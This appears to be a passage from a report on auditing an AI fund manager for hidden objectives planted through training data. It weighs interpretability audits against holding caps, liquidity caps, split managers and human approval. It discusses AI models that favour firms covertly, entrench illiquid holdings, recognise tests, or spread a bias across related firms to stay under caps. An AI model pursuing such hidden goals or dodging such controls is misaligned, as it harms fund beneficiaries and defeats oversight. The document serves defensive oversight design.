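> We tested the manager identified in the attached manifest for favouritism toward ten named firms. Each firm's test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting favouritism that raised the manager's buy rate from 50 to 55 per cent. We found no favouritism. We did not test for favouritism that depends on special circumstances or examine the model's internals. The manager may have recognised our files as tests.

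To demonstrate a hidden objective, auditors would usually need white-box access or the training data. With the training data, they might find documents written to make the manager loyal to the transformer maker's owner, and show that a copy trained without those documents treats the firm normally. Auditors will reach the highest grade less often for entrenchment, because there is usually a reasonable case for holding an illiquid asset.

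Publishing a firm's name too early could harm the firm. In the first example, a positive audit leaves a 79 per cent chance that the manager has no hidden objective. Even if the manager has one, the firm that benefits may not know about it. Until they reach at least the fourth grade, the auditors should name firms only to the fund and the legislature.

The fund shouldn't wait that long to act, because the first steps are cheap. In the earlier example of a $100 billion fund, an honest manager with a 1 per cent forecast holds the transformer maker one percentage point above its benchmark weight. That extra holding is worth about $5 million a year after allowing for risk. Cutting the holding to its benchmark weight for three months would cost about $1.25 million, plus trading costs, if the suspicion were wrong.

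Auditors may also have to revise an opinion between audits. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A fund's auditors should say in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as an unexplained change to the prompts or the discovery of a similar fault in another customer's manager.

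### Limits that work without reading the model

A fund could also accept that it may never detect a hidden objective, and limit what the AI manager could do to pursue one. No source in this field compares these safeguards with interpretability audits for an AI fund manager, so this comparison rests on the earlier examples.

A holding limit works whatever the manager's motives are, and whether or not the manager recognises tests. In the $100 billion fund, the favour put an extra $500 million into the transformer maker. If there is a 5 per cent chance that such a favour exists, the expected extra investment is $25 million. A clean result from an audit with a 50 per cent chance of detecting the favour reduces this to $14 million, and a clean result from one with a 22 per cent chance reduces it to $22 million. The cap of 0.1 percentage points described earlier limits the favour to $100 million,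 so the expected extra investment is at most $5 million even without an audit.

The cap is expensive if the manager is honest and good at its job. A position that would have been worth $5 million a year is worth slightly less than $1 million under the cap. With 20 such positions, the fund would give up about $81 million a year. The cap also needs to cover the combined shares and bonds of all companies with the same owner, or the manager could spread the favour among them. The cap doesn't stop the manager from voting for the beneficiary's directors or steering money away from its competitors.

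To guard against entrenchment, the fund could cap the cost of selling its whole portfolio. In the earlier $1 trillion fund, that cost was $11.6 billion when 20 per cent was in illiquid assets. A cap of $12 billion would keep the illiquid share below about 21 per cent. Someone other than the manager would have to estimate the selling costs, since a low estimate would let the manager buy more illiquid assets.

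Splitting the fund among rival managers would reduce the amount of money one manager's bias could move and make that bias easier to see. If three managers from different suppliers each ran a third of the $100 billion fund, the same bias in one of them would move about $167 million instead of $500 million, and its holdings would stand out from those of the other two. But managers from different suppliers can share a bias. Microsoft was among the top three stocks for all seven models that Zhi and colleagues tested. An insider who controlled a data feed used by all three managers could also mislead them all.

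Human approval is most useful for decisions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as buying a power station, voting on the supplier's merger or changing the mandate. Requiring it for every decision would be impractical. If a manager made 2,000 decisions a day and each took ten minutes to check, the fund would need about 42 reviewers working eight-hour days. The reviewers would still see only the proposals the manager chose to make, and they could also favour a firm themselves.

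These safeguards are a stronger first defence than today's audits because they don't depend on a detection rate that nobody has measured. But they can't reveal the cause of a favour, and a manager could continue a small one within the limits for years. An audit can uncover such a favour, and the risk of being caught may deter an insider from planting one.

Better audits could also let the fund relax its limits. If auditors showed in a realistic auditing game that they caught 83 per cent of hidden objectives, with a 10 per cent false alarm rate, a clean result would reduce the probability of a hidden objective from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. The fund could then raise the cap from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, and the expected amount of favoured money would still be about $5 million. With the same 20 positions, the cap's annual cost would fall from $81 million to $25 million.
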